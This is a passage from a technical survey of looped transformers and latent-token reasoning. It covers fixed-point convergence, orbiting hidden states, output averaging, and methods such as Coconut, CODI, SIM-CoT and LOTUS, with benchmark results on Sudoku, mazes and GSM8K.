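Huang and colleagues work out what it would take for a small residual to prove an answer correct. Suppose that near a fixed point each update brings states closer by a factor of at least $L < 1$. A state with residual $r$ is then at most $r/(1-L)$ away from that fixed point. Suppose also that the fixed point gives the right answer, that every correct symbol there beats its nearest competitor by a score of at least $\gamma$, and that moving the state by one unit changes this lead by at most $G$. The decoded answer is then right if

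$$r < (1-L)\,\frac{\gamma}{G}$$

With $L = 0.9$, $\gamma = 2$ and $G = 4$, the residual must be below 0.05. But the argument works only if the nearby fixed point is correct, which we can't tell from the residual.

Even when updates are completely path-independent, reaching the same fixed point from every starting state, that point can be a wrong answer. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* guarantees a single fixed point by keeping the carry small, and *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee from strong input injection. The second paper's Sudoku model had an injection strength of 0.47 after training, and its repeated updates reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of puzzles. On one of those puzzles, all eight starting states led to the right answer. When the strength was reduced to 0.1, the updates didn't settle. Above 0.7, they settled within a few steps on a single fixed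 point, but it no longer solved the puzzle.

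## Getting stable answers from states that never settle

Yang and colleagues want looped models to reach fixed points because fixed points "guarantee convergence rather than oscillation or divergence" when the model runs longer. But a user only needs the answer to stay the same, and many different hidden states can decode to the same solved Sudoku. Some computations also have to keep changing the state, because each update produces a result that the next one needs.

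You can't tell from accuracy alone whether a loop settles. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained ten tiny networks that differed only in their initial weights. Each network had to decide whether a signal was positive or negative and remember the decision if the signal disappeared. All ten were 100% accurate. Kim then increased the evidence against the decision each network was holding. In five networks, the fixed point for that decision vanished. In a sixth, it survived but became unstable, and the state could keep circling without settling. In one orbit that Kim traced, each turn took about 42 updates.

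### Orbits and sliders in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues saw similar motion in Huginn, although nothing in its training loss called for it. They plotted the hidden states of individual tokens along the six directions in which the states of the whole text varied most. Many tokens simply converged, but some didn't:

- The "3" in a maths question beginning "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette" fell into an orbit that was visible in all six directions.
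- Words such as "makes" and "thinks", which determine the structure of a response, often orbited too.
- The word "wrong", in an unsafe request that the model went on to refuse, drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues call this a slider.

They suggest that orbits might work like the periodic patterns that ordinary transformers sometimes use for arithmetic, and that the model might use a slider to count updates. They didn't test either idea.

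These tokens are rare, and how often they occur depends on the prompt. Blayney and colleagues estimated the 0.02% share from school maths questions without a system prompt. With the long persona description that Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots, the share was 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. Replacing that description with padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length explains only part of the increase. Blayney and colleagues chose their detection thresholds by eye, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

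Other measurements also suggest that Huginn mostly settles. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that the relative change in Huginn's state shrank over 32 updates, averaged over 1,000 text sequences. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) compared how five model configurations respond to small disturbances. Huginn was the only one that shrank them, with a ratio of 0.892. However, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) shows Huginn's later tokens settling before its earlier ones.

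### Whether the motion does any work

The best evidence that oscillation can help comes from a Sudoku model. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied the Fixed-Point Reasoner, whose state often alternates as it approaches a solution. They halved the alternating part of every update from a chosen point onwards. Starting before the decoded answer had stabilised lowered accuracy by 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing a similar amount of movement in a direction that didn't oscillate lowered it by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Accuracy didn't change when they started halving after the answer had stabilised. The early oscillation therefore seems to contribute to the reasoning, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

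Once the answer is stable, a slow oscillation only delays settling. An oscillation that keeps 99% of its size at each update needs 688 updates to shrink to a thousandth of its original size. Park and Rusch prove, for the linear approximation near a fixed point, that if the oscillation also feeds into the rest of the state, the whole state settles at that slow rate. The Fixed-Point Reasoner's median settling time fell from 218 layer applications to 162 when the slow oscillation was factored out.

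The Quotient Recurrent Reasoner allows one kind of motion to continue forever. It treats each position's vector as a list of complex numbers, and its decoder gives the same answer if all the numbers at that position rotate by the same angle. The model therefore ignores such rotations when it checks for convergence. For example, a state that changes from $3+4i$ to $-4+3i$ has moved 7.1 units, but only by rotating 90 degrees. After the model rotates it back, the difference is zero. The design also prevents this rotation from disturbing the rest of the state.

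This model solved 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 91.5% for the published Fixed-Point Reasoner. On Maze-Unique it solved 97.0%, compared with 94.7% for a Fixed-Point Reasoner that Park and Rusch trained themselves. The rotation doesn't account for all of the gain, because the model also uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Without momentum, the Sudoku score fell to 87.8%.

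### Averaging the decoded scores

An orbit is a problem when it passes through both right and wrong answers. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) ran the published Equilibrium Reasoner on one maze for 512 updates without noise. The state stayed in a bounded region and repeatedly traced a loop. Along the loop, the decoded answer alternated between correct and incorrect, so the result depended on when the run stopped.

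Their method leaves the state moving and stabilises the answer instead:

1. Run the updates as usual to get the states $s_1, \ldots, s_T$.
2. Decode every state with the output head $g$, which gives each possible symbol in each cell a score.
3. Discard the scores from the first $B$ states, which may come from before the state reached its long-run pattern.
4. Average the remaining scores.
5. In each cell, choose the symbol with the highest average.

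The average is

$$\hat z = \frac{1}{T-B}\sum_{t=B+1}^{T} g(s_t)$$

Averaging the outputs decoded from several states adds no weights. The Equilibrium Reasoner's output head is linear, so averaging the states first and decoding once gives the same result with less computation.

Suppose a maze cell is on the correct path, and the state alternates between A and B. State A gives "path" a score of 3 and "not path" a score of 1. State B gives them scores of 0 and 1.

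| Updates | State | Answer from the final state | Average scores | Answer from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | path | 3, 1 | path |
| 2 | B | not path | 1.5, 1 | path |
| 3 | A | path | 2, 1 | path |
| 4 | B | not path | 1.5, 1 | path |
| 5 | A | path | 1.8, 1 | path |
| 100 | B | not path | 1.5, 1 | path |
| 101 | A | path | 1.51, 1 | path |

The final-state answer keeps flipping forever, while the average scores approach 1.5 for "path" and 1 for the other answer. A majority vote would tie after every even number of updates. The average favors "path" because it leads by 2 in state A and trails by only 1 in state B.

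Early states can distort the average for a long time. If ten states before the cycle each favoured "not path" by 5, the average would take about 100 more updates to recover. Discarding those ten states would remove the distortion immediately.

### Why one more update leaves the average unchanged

Moving the averaging window forward by one update adds one set of scores and removes another, so the average changes by

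$$\frac{g(s_{T+1}) - g(s_{B+1})}{T-B}$$

If every score stays between −10 and 10 and the window holds 500 states, this change is at most 0.04. It approaches zero as the window grows.

The method is named after the invariant measure, the probability distribution formed by the share of time the state spends in each region over the long run. It is called invariant because an update moves individual states but leaves the distribution unchanged. In the example, A and B each have probability one half. If the state settles at a fixed point, all the probability is on that point, so averaging gives the same answer as ordinary decoding.

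Inui and colleagues assume that these shares converge and that the scores stay bounded. The shares can fail to converge even when the scores are bounded. Suppose the state spends 1 update near A, then 10 near B, 100 near A, 1,000 near B, and so on. Its share of time near A is 91% after 111 updates and 9% after 1,111, and never converges. Steady drift can also break the assumptions. If a wrong symbol's score rises by 0.1 at every update, its running average still rises by 0.05 per update, so averaging delays the error but doesn't prevent it. The method allows the invariant measure to depend on the starting state, so it doesn't require path independence.

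### Two ways to train with the average

The method that takes less compute keeps a trained model's recurrent block and retrains only its output head. The training program runs 384 updates, discards the first 84 states, averages the scores from the remaining states and applies the loss to that average. No gradient passes through the updates.

The other method trains the whole model from scratch with Huang and colleagues' segmented training, but applies the loss to the average scores from each segment of 36 updates. Each segment starts a new average, so each average covers only states that the same weights produced.

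In the main tests, Inui and colleagues averaged over all states, starting from the first update. They ran 512 updates on mazes and 1,024 on Sudokus. The smaller models in the table lack the 16 extra positions that the original model uses as working space.

| Model | Decoding | Maze-Unique | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Equilibrium Reasoner | Final state | 89.4% | 96.2% |
| Same model, retrained head | Average | 91.6% | 95.4% |
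| Trained from scratch | Average | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Smaller, trained from scratch | Final state | 82.9% | 96.2% |
| Smaller, trained from scratch | Average | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Retraining the published model's head for final-state decoding didn't improve either score, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain on mazes. The last two rows give the best comparison for training from scratch, because Inui and colleagues trained both kinds of model themselves. The maze gap is less certain than it looks because the final-state models' scores had a standard deviation of 21 points across three runs.

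The smaller models trained with averaging moved much more than the others. On both tasks, the hidden state in about half of their runs still changed by at least 5% in one or more of the last 64 updates, although this share also varied widely between training runs. Yet more than 97% of these moving runs gave the same correct answer throughout those 64 updates. With final-state decoding, only about 12% of the moving runs did so.

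### Stable wrong answers

Averaging can also make an error permanent. If state B in the earlier example gave "not path" a score of 3 instead of 1, the long-run averages would be 1.5 for "path" and 2 for "not path". The final state would still be right at every other update, but the average would eventually be wrong at every update.

This happened on Sudoku when Inui and colleagues retrained only the head. About 4% of the published model's runs hadn't settled. With final-state decoding, the answer was still changing in 96% of those runs. Averaging with the retrained head reduced that to 17%, but in 80% of those runs the answer was now wrong and stayed the same throughout the last 64 updates.

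These runs explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy from 96.2% to 95.4%. Most of it must come from the settled runs, which were all correct with final-state decoding. With averaging, the answers in 0.8% of the settled runs were still changing at the end, probably because the average included early states. Discarding those states might have recovered most of the loss, but Inui and colleagues don't report that test.

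They also retrained the head of an older convolutional maze solver. The solver had trained on small mazes whose starting cell has one exit, and they tested it on mazes as large as 99×99 whose starting cell has up to four. On mazes with two exits, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 84.5%. On mazes with three, the share of answers that kept changing fell from 17% to 1%, but the share of stable wrong answers rose from 58% to 70%. Accuracy on these mazes therefore rose by only three points, or three more mazes out of 95.

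### When every update must change the answer

Averaging assumes that the right answer is the same at every update. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, studied a task where it changes each time. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of ones and zeros that a fixed rule rewrites at every step. A cell's new value is 1 if exactly one of these statements is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are

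> 0001000 → 0011100 → 0110010

Each update of the looped model has to advance the row by one step, so a model that settles has stopped computing. Averaging outputs across updates would mix rows from different time steps.

The state still needs protection from errors. Suppose a number close to 1 or −1 represents a bit that flips at every step, and each update reverses the number's sign and halves the error. Starting at 1.2, the state becomes −1.1, then 1.05, then −1.025, so the error shrinks while the state keeps changing. An update that brought every pair of states closer together couldn't do this, because it would also merge the two bit values.

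Kavuncu and Hafez trained small models on 1 to 12 steps of Rule 30 and tested them at 60 steps, with five training runs per design. A row counted as correct only if all 64 cells were right.

| Design | Rows right at step 60 | Updates to halve a small error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0% | 39 |
| Plain loop with input injection | 0% | 32 |
| Plain loop with a carry of 0.9 | 99.56% | 6 |
| Fixed-Point Reasoner's residual scaling | 99.95% | 1 |
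| LSTM-UT | 99.67% | 4 |
| LSTM-UT without a forget gate | 43.17% | 5 |

The plain loop fails somewhere between 18 and 31 steps, but changing only its carry from 1 to 0.9 let it reach 60. An error in a direction that the layers don't correct persists when the carry is 1, but shrinks by about 10% per update when it is 0.9.

Residual scaling worked even though Movahedi and colleagues designed it to help a model reach a fixed point. Here it keeps only about 14% of the old state directly at each update, which removes errors quickly, while the layers still compute the next row. Keeping so little of the old state would stop the state from changing only if the complete update, including the layers, drew all states together.

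LSTM-UT adds a second vector $c$, called a cell, which the loop updates separately from its main state $x$:

$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot \tilde c, \qquad x' = h + o \odot \tanh(c')$$

Here $h$ is the output of the transformer block, $\tilde c$ is new content for the cell, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The model computes the gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ from its current state, and their entries are between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f$ is a carry that can change at every update. Without it, errors stay in the cell, and only two of five training runs reached step 60.

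The gates matter more when the model has to remember an earlier row. After training on up to 20 steps, LSTM-UT recalled 68% of the requested rows exactly, compared with 54% for the plain loop, 54% with a carry of 0.9 and 40% with residual scaling. A fixed carry keeps the same fraction of old information and old errors, while a gate can keep some parts of the state for longer. Adding a gate to the plain loop gave similar recall to LSTM-UT but didn't help it reach step 60. Adding both a gate and a fixed carry of 0.9 worked in only two of five runs, so a low carry isn't enough in every design. All these models are tiny, and Rule 30 has no noise or hidden information.

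### Choosing what to stabilise

A fixed point is a sensible goal when the task has one final answer and the model's settled states usually decode to it. The model can then stop updating once its state stops changing. If the state is still oscillating, it is safer to wait until the decoded answer has stopped changing before applying damping.

Averaging makes more sense when the right answer stays the same but the state keeps orbiting. A builder should first decode the states along the orbit for some problems with known answers, and check that the average favours the right answer. Averaging would not fix Buehlmaier's copying model, which decodes correctly for only a few updates, because the later states would eventually outweigh the correct ones. A large gain also seems unlikely in Huginn, where nearly all tokens settle. Inui and colleagues tested only mazes and Sudokus, so the method's value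 for language models is unknown.

If each update should produce a different result, the state has to keep moving, so a small residual would be a warning sign. In this case, the builder should limit the carry, test whether small errors shrink, and compare every output with the correct result for that step. The task determines how many updates to run.

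## Feeding hidden states back as input tokens

Methods for stabilising a depth loop rely on repeating the same update, so they don't carry over directly to latent tokens, whose context grows with every pass. The question stays in that context, so it doesn't need to be injected again. The weak point is the hidden state being fed back, which goes straight from the model's last layer into the first, although pretraining has prepared the first layer only for word embeddings.

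### How Coconut replaces written steps

Coconut starts from a model that Hao and colleagues first train on questions with written solutions. They then replace the written steps with latent tokens, working from the beginning of the solution. With two latent tokens per step, a three-step problem goes through these stages:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
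| 1 | 2 latent tokens, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | 4 latent tokens, step 3, answer |
| 3 | 6 latent tokens, answer |

The loss covers only the words after the latent tokens, so a latent token doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what comes next. At test time the model uses a fixed number of latent tokens, which worked about as well as training a classifier to decide when to stop.

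Hao and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 and published the results in December 2024. ProntoQA and ProsQA are sets of logic puzzles about invented concepts. ProsQA is harder because the model has to find a path through a graph with many dead ends. The scores are percentages.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
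| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| The stages, with blank "pause" tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| The stages, with no extra tokens | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

On GSM8K, latent tokens gave two-thirds of the improvement that written steps gave, with about a third as many tokens. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but latent tokens contributed little to this, because a model that went through the same stages with blank tokens, or with none, came within two points of Coconut (last two rows). GSM8K is better evidence for the latent tokens, because they beat blank tokens by ten points on it.

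The earlier training stages are necessary. When Hao and colleagues skipped them and trained directly on the final stage, the model did no better than one that answered immediately.

### Several candidate steps in one vector

A latent token can represent several things at once, because a vector can be a sum of others, while a written step names only one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) use this in *Reasoning by Superposition* to prove that latent tokens can search a graph efficiently. Their model gets a list of directed links, a starting node and two possible destinations, and must identify the one that can be reached from the start. A two-layer transformer solves this with $D$ latent tokens, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes.

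The idea is easiest to see if every node has an embedding of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Suppose the search has reached nodes A, B and C. A single vector can hold all three:

$$z = \frac{u_A + u_B + u_C}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The dot product of $z$ with $u_B$ is about 0.58, while its dot product with the embedding of any unreached node is zero, so the next pass can use these values to distinguish the nodes in the set. Attention then selects every link that starts at one of these nodes and adds the node at the other end. This is breadth-first search, which explores all the paths from the start at once. After $D$ rounds, the vector contains every reachable node, and the model picks the destination that the vector contains.

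The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps needs a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ for a graph with $n$ nodes, but nobody has shown that a shorter written method is impossible. The proof also relies on every token's embedding being at right angles to the rest, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so its embeddings overlap and a sum of many would be harder to read. A depth loop with enough padding can search a graph in only about $\log_2 n$ updates by doubling the distance it covers with each update.

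In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer model with latent tokens did better on this task than a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps. The two-layer model's latent tokens represented several search paths at once, although it was trained on only the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) develops a theory of how training produces latent tokens like these.

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Hao and colleagues interrupted Coconut after one or two latent tokens and measured the probability of each concept it could name next. In one puzzle, the most likely concept after one latent token was "lempus" (0.33). After two, it was "rorpus" (0.87), which the model could reach only through a different first step, so the first latent token hadn't fixed the model's choice. But this doesn't establish that the latent token was carrying out several searches, because an ordinary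 model's next-word probabilities can also be spread over several options.

### Why this form is fragile

A model uses its final hidden state to score possible next words, and this state need not resemble any word's embedding. How much they differ depends partly on whether the model uses the same matrix to embed words and to score them. Many small models do, so a hidden state that gives a word a high score also points towards that word's embedding. Models with two separate matrices lack this link.

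Any error in a latent token also becomes part of the next input. Written reasoning is partly protected from this because picking a single word can round away small errors. If an error lowers the probability of the right next word from 80% to 70%, a model that always picks the most likely word still picks the same one, and the next position receives exactly the same embedding. The error can still reach later positions through the attention cache. A latent token isn't rounded, so the next pass receives the whole error and may enlarge it. But rounding would also reduce a sum of several candidates to one, so a design that keeps alternatives open has to give up some of this protection.

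### Latent tokens that become alike

In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Coconut with increasing numbers of latent steps. Accuracy generally rose from one step to four, then dropped to 12.5% with five, below the 19.1% of a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. In the failed model, the latent tokens had moved closer to one another and further from the centre of the vocabulary's embeddings. When passed through the output head, they decoded mostly to numbers, while a successful model's latent tokens also decoded to operators such as plus and minus, which the model needs to combine the numbers. Adding latent tokens risks this collapse, but it doesn't happen in every training run.

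Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) found in *Latent Thoughts Tuning* that latent tokens for different questions became alike in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used Coconut to run six latent tokens on each of 20 questions and plotted the vectors in three dimensions. After two steps, the vectors for all the questions nearly coincided. Vectors that coincide carry nothing specific to their question, though later positions can still attend to the question's words. A three-dimensional plot can hide differences in other directions, but the accuracy figures, averaged over four sets of maths problems, support the same conclusion.

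| Model | Written chain of thought | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.9 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.5 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 41.5 |

Of these three models, only the largest has separate matrices for embedding and scoring words. This fits the explanation that hidden states make poor inputs, although the models also differ in size.

### How a mixture turns into a single word

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, tested whether pretrained models can keep a mixture when the input is a weighted sum of word embeddings, which some latent-reasoning methods use in place of hidden states. One input was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". Asked its colour, a model that kept the mixture would give red a probability of 50% and green and blue 25% each. Across six such triples and ten wordings of the question, red got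 99.5%.

Backour identifies three separate causes of this distortion. The first is the architecture, because even randomly initialised transformers distort mixtures. The second is training, which makes the distortion much worse. On a scale from 0 (the final layer switches abruptly at 50%) to 1 (it preserves the proportions exactly), Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.33 and untrained copies of it scored 0.73. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13 and its untrained copies scored 0.61. In both model families tested, larger trained models preserved mixtures less well.

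The third cause is the softmax, and it would remain even if the layers preserved mixtures perfectly. Suppose the mixture contains a share $w$ of A and $1-w$ of B, and let $u = 2w - 1$, so that $u$ is 0 for an even mixture and 1 for pure A. When the model converts its scores into probabilities and uses these as the next mixture, $u$ changes according to

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{b + L u_t}{2}\right)$$

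Here $L$ measures how differently A and B rank the two possible continuations, and $b$ is any preference they share. If $b$ is 0, each step multiplies a small imbalance by about $L/2$, so an even mixture is unstable when $L$ is above 2 and stable when $L$ is below 2. The table shows the percentage of A after each step.

| $L$ | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 60 | 69 | 82 | 93 | 97 |
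| 4 | 45 | 40 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 52 | 51 | 51 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 49 | 49 |

A slight majority grows until it makes up the whole mixture when $L = 4$, whereas with $L = 1$ the mixture becomes almost even and the model loses the information about which option had the majority. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, $L$ was mostly above 2, so small majorities grew.

Coconut has no softmax between latent tokens, so the third cause doesn't apply to it directly. The other two causes were measured in models that hadn't been trained to use mixtures. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, whom Backour also cites, found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch with latent tokens. In pretrained models, even after fine-tuning, the mixture either collapsed or went unused. This result and the embedding assumption in the proof make superposition a poor reason to add latent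 tokens to an existing language model.

### Late steps that undo a correct answer

Even when latent tokens work, more of them can hurt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, followed a small Coconut model through six latent steps on ProsQA. They decoded the most likely concepts after each step and distinguished three overlapping stages:

- **Frontier advancement**, in steps 1 to 4 of their main example. The likeliest concepts lie further and further along the graph, and possible answers appear towards the end.
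- **Candidate organisation**, in steps 3 to 5. Few new concepts appear, and probability shifts towards the possible answers.
- **Answer revision**, in steps 4 to 6. The model mostly reorders answers it already has, and the right one can lose its lead.

To test whether the early stage needs continuous vectors, researchers replaced one latent token with its most likely word and let the model continue. The replacement greatly delayed the model's progress towards the right answer, whereas a random disturbance of similar size did little harm. This suggests that, at least in this model, the early latent tokens held useful information that a single word could not carry.

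In runs that had formed an answer by the third step, later steps corrected some wrong answers but turned some right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy barely changed.

Chen and colleagues also stopped six trained models at the first step that gave a correct answer, which raised accuracy. This result shows less than it seems to, because hindsight would also help a model that guessed at random. Their practical method does not use hindsight. A small added network uses the latent tokens so far to estimate how much the best later answer would improve on the best one yet, and the program ends the latent stretch earlier when the estimated improvement is small. This method raised accuracy in every setting they tested and did not require retraining the language model. The largest gain was on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, where a GPT-2 Coconut model rose from 71.7% to 78.9%. The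 largest reduction in latent steps was 29.0%.

### Giving each latent token a target

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse in Coconut to its loss, which doesn't specify what each latent token should contain. Their method, SIM-CoT, adds a second language model during training that receives only latent token $k$ and must write out step $k$ of the solution. If the latent token has lost the operator, the second model can't write the step, and the resulting loss changes the weights that produced the token. The second model is discarded after training, so answering takes no extra computation.

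On GPT-2, SIM-CoT raised Coconut's GSM8K score from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% for written reasoning. SIM-CoT also remained stable with eight latent steps of two vectors each. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised Coconut's score from 33.2% to 42.2%, but written reasoning reached 58.4%.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) supervises hidden states at only one position and needs no training stages. The same model learns two tasks together. As a teacher, it writes out every step of the solution except the last, then gives the answer. As a student, it runs six latent tokens and then answers. Both put the words "The answer is:" before the answer, and an extra loss pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's in every layer. By that point the teacher has processed the written steps, so its hidden states can carry the reasoning that the student has to do without words.

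CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K with GPT-2, against 44.1% for written reasoning, and 55.6% against 61.6% with Llama 3.2 1B. Removing parts of the method from the GPT-2 version had these effects:

| Version | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.7% |
| No loss at the colon | 24.5% |
| Separate teacher, trained beforehand | 27.1% |
| Teacher also sees the last written step | 31.7% |
| No extra layers between output and input | 42.5% |

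The last written step already contains the result, so a teacher given that step can copy the number without passing on the reasoning. The extra layers in the bottom row convert each final hidden state before it is fed back as input, which should reduce the mismatch with word embeddings. They added only about one point, so in this small model the lack of a training target mattered far more than the mismatch.

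Both CODI and Coconut were most accurate with six latent tokens. Shen and colleagues suggest that most of the problems need no more than six steps, and that longer sequences are harder to train. Accuracy alone doesn't prove that CODI or SIM-CoT uses its latent tokens as intended. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines how Coconut and CODI use theirs.

### Mixing in word embeddings

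Liu and colleagues address the mismatch directly. They build each latent token from the hidden state $h$ and the average embedding of the likely next words, weighted by their probabilities:

$$z = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\sum_w p(w)\,e(w)$$

The second part always lies within the region covered by averages of word embeddings. Mixing it in therefore reduces the hidden state's distance from that region to at most $\alpha$ times its original value. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the distance at least halves.

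LT-Tuning keeps the written solution and inserts latent tokens wherever the model's confidence in the next word is low. The words between these tokens regularly return the model to ordinary inputs, which doesn't happen in Coconut.

On the same four sets of problems, LT-Tuning averaged 36.4% with the 1B model, 52.4% with 3B and 68.8% with 8B, compared with 29.9%, 50.5% and 61.7% for written reasoning. In ablations of the 8B model, using the raw hidden state in place of the mixture lowered the average to 45.3%, which was much worse than the 61.6% from replacing the latent tokens with blank ones. In the 3B model, where the mismatch should be smaller, using the raw hidden state lowered the average by 8.0 points, compared with 23.5 in the 8B model.

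The weighted average brings back the softmax, so LT-Tuning may be vulnerable to the third kind of collapse that Backour describes. In Liu and colleagues' plots, the vectors for different questions stayed apart for all six latent tokens, which rules out the collapse they saw in Coconut. The plots don't rule out the loss of alternatives within a single question.

### Optimising the vectors for each question

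Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, leave the model's weights alone and search for good latent vectors separately for each question. Their method, LTPO, adds several placeholder tokens to the prompt and treats their embeddings $H$ as adjustable. At each step it adds random noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$, runs the model, computes a reward $R$ and updates

$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\, R(H+\varepsilon)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

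where $\eta$ is the step size. On average, this moves the vectors in directions that increase the reward. After a set number of steps, the model writes its answer with the final vectors in place. No final hidden state goes back in as input, so this method avoids Coconut's mismatch instead of repairing it.

The reward measures how confident the model is in its next-token predictions at the placeholders, so the search doesn't need to be given the correct answers. But a model can be confident in a wrong answer, just as a depth loop can settle on one.

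With Llama 3.1 8B, LTPO averaged 48.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for ordinary written reasoning. Adding untuned placeholders to the prompt raised the average to 45.9%, so the search itself added less than three points. Ye and colleagues emphasise the AIME competition problems, on which a rival method with trained latent vectors scored zero, but each year's test has only 30 problems. With Llama, LTPO solved five from 2024, compared with three for untuned placeholders. With Qwen3 14B, it solved three from each year, the same as written reasoning.

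### The gap to written chain of thought

Matching written reasoning turned out to be much easier on GPT-2 than on larger models. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (June 2026), Fan, Svete and Lee proposed LOTUS, which combines latent tokens with a loop. The table compares it with earlier methods on GSM8K. The 8B model's figures come from Wei and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues didn't train LOTUS at that size.

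| Model | Written steps | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 | – |

The best earlier method trails written reasoning by 0.1 points on GPT-2 and by 9.2 points at 3B. LOTUS reduces the 3B gap to 1.5 points, and adding CODI's loss reduces it to 0.9.

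LOTUS places 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each written step. The whole model processes all of them in parallel and repeats this six times. Each time, the input is the blank positions' learned embeddings $E$ plus their final hidden states from the time before:

$$h^{(t)} = f\big(E + h^{(t-1)}\big)$$

As in Coconut, the model feeds its final hidden states back in as inputs, but it returns them to the same positions. The question stays available through the attention cache, so this is also a depth loop with input injection. After the last update, one loss trains the model to predict a particular token of the written solution at each position, using the ordinary output head. A second loss trains the answer.

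Because the positions run in parallel, the 3B model's reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written steps. When the written steps were full sentences instead of short equations, latent reasoning took 141 milliseconds and written steps took 964, with almost equal accuracy (68.1% and 68.4%, respectively).

Both the loop and the supervision contributed. Without the loss on written steps, accuracy was 63.3%. With one position per block instead of 25, it was 49.7%, so the number of positions matters too. Separate models trained with fewer updates did far worse:

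| Updates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with this number | 14.6 | 23.2 | 52.6 | 68.1 | 70.0 |
| Trained with six, stopped early | 40.0 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the results in the first row to less refinement. That can't fully explain them, because the model trained with six updates scored 40.0% when it stopped after two, far more than the model trained with two. A 3B model trained to answer immediately scored 38.3%. Something else must therefore have gone wrong when training with few updates, so the first row overstates how much each update computes. A seventh update lowered the six-update model's accuracy slightly, to 69.3%.

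The written baseline, whose solutions are strings of equations averaging about 28 tokens, is also weaker than it looks. When Ye and colleagues let the same 3B model write freely without any fine-tuning, it scored 69.6% on GSM8K, and 76.7% with untuned placeholders in the prompt. LOTUS comes close to a model that has learned to write very short solutions, which isn't the best the same model can do in words.

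LOTUS also needs a written solution for every training problem, and it uses a fixed number of blocks. Six blocks are enough for 99% of GSM8K problems, and the model has to write out the rest of any longer solution. Fan and colleagues tested only school-level maths, so their results don't show whether the method works in other subjects.

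## Adding repeated updates to an existing model

Pretraining a looped language model can take hundreds of billions of tokens, so a developer who wants repeated updates may prefer to add them to an ordinary model that is already trained. Re-running some of that model's layers requires no training. Training a small module to adjust the final hidden state takes some computation, and continuing to train the whole model with a loop takes the most. Each method also adds computation to every answer, so it has to improve the answers more than the same computation would without a loop.

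### Why repeating ordinary layers usually hurts

In an ordinary model, each layer receives states only from the layer just before it. If layers 10 to 13 run twice, layer 10 receives the output of layer 13, and layer 14 receives a state that those layers have updated twice, which never happened in training. Repetition is possible because the residual stream gives every layer's input and output the same width and a similar format, but the extra updates can push the state outside the range that later layers handle well.

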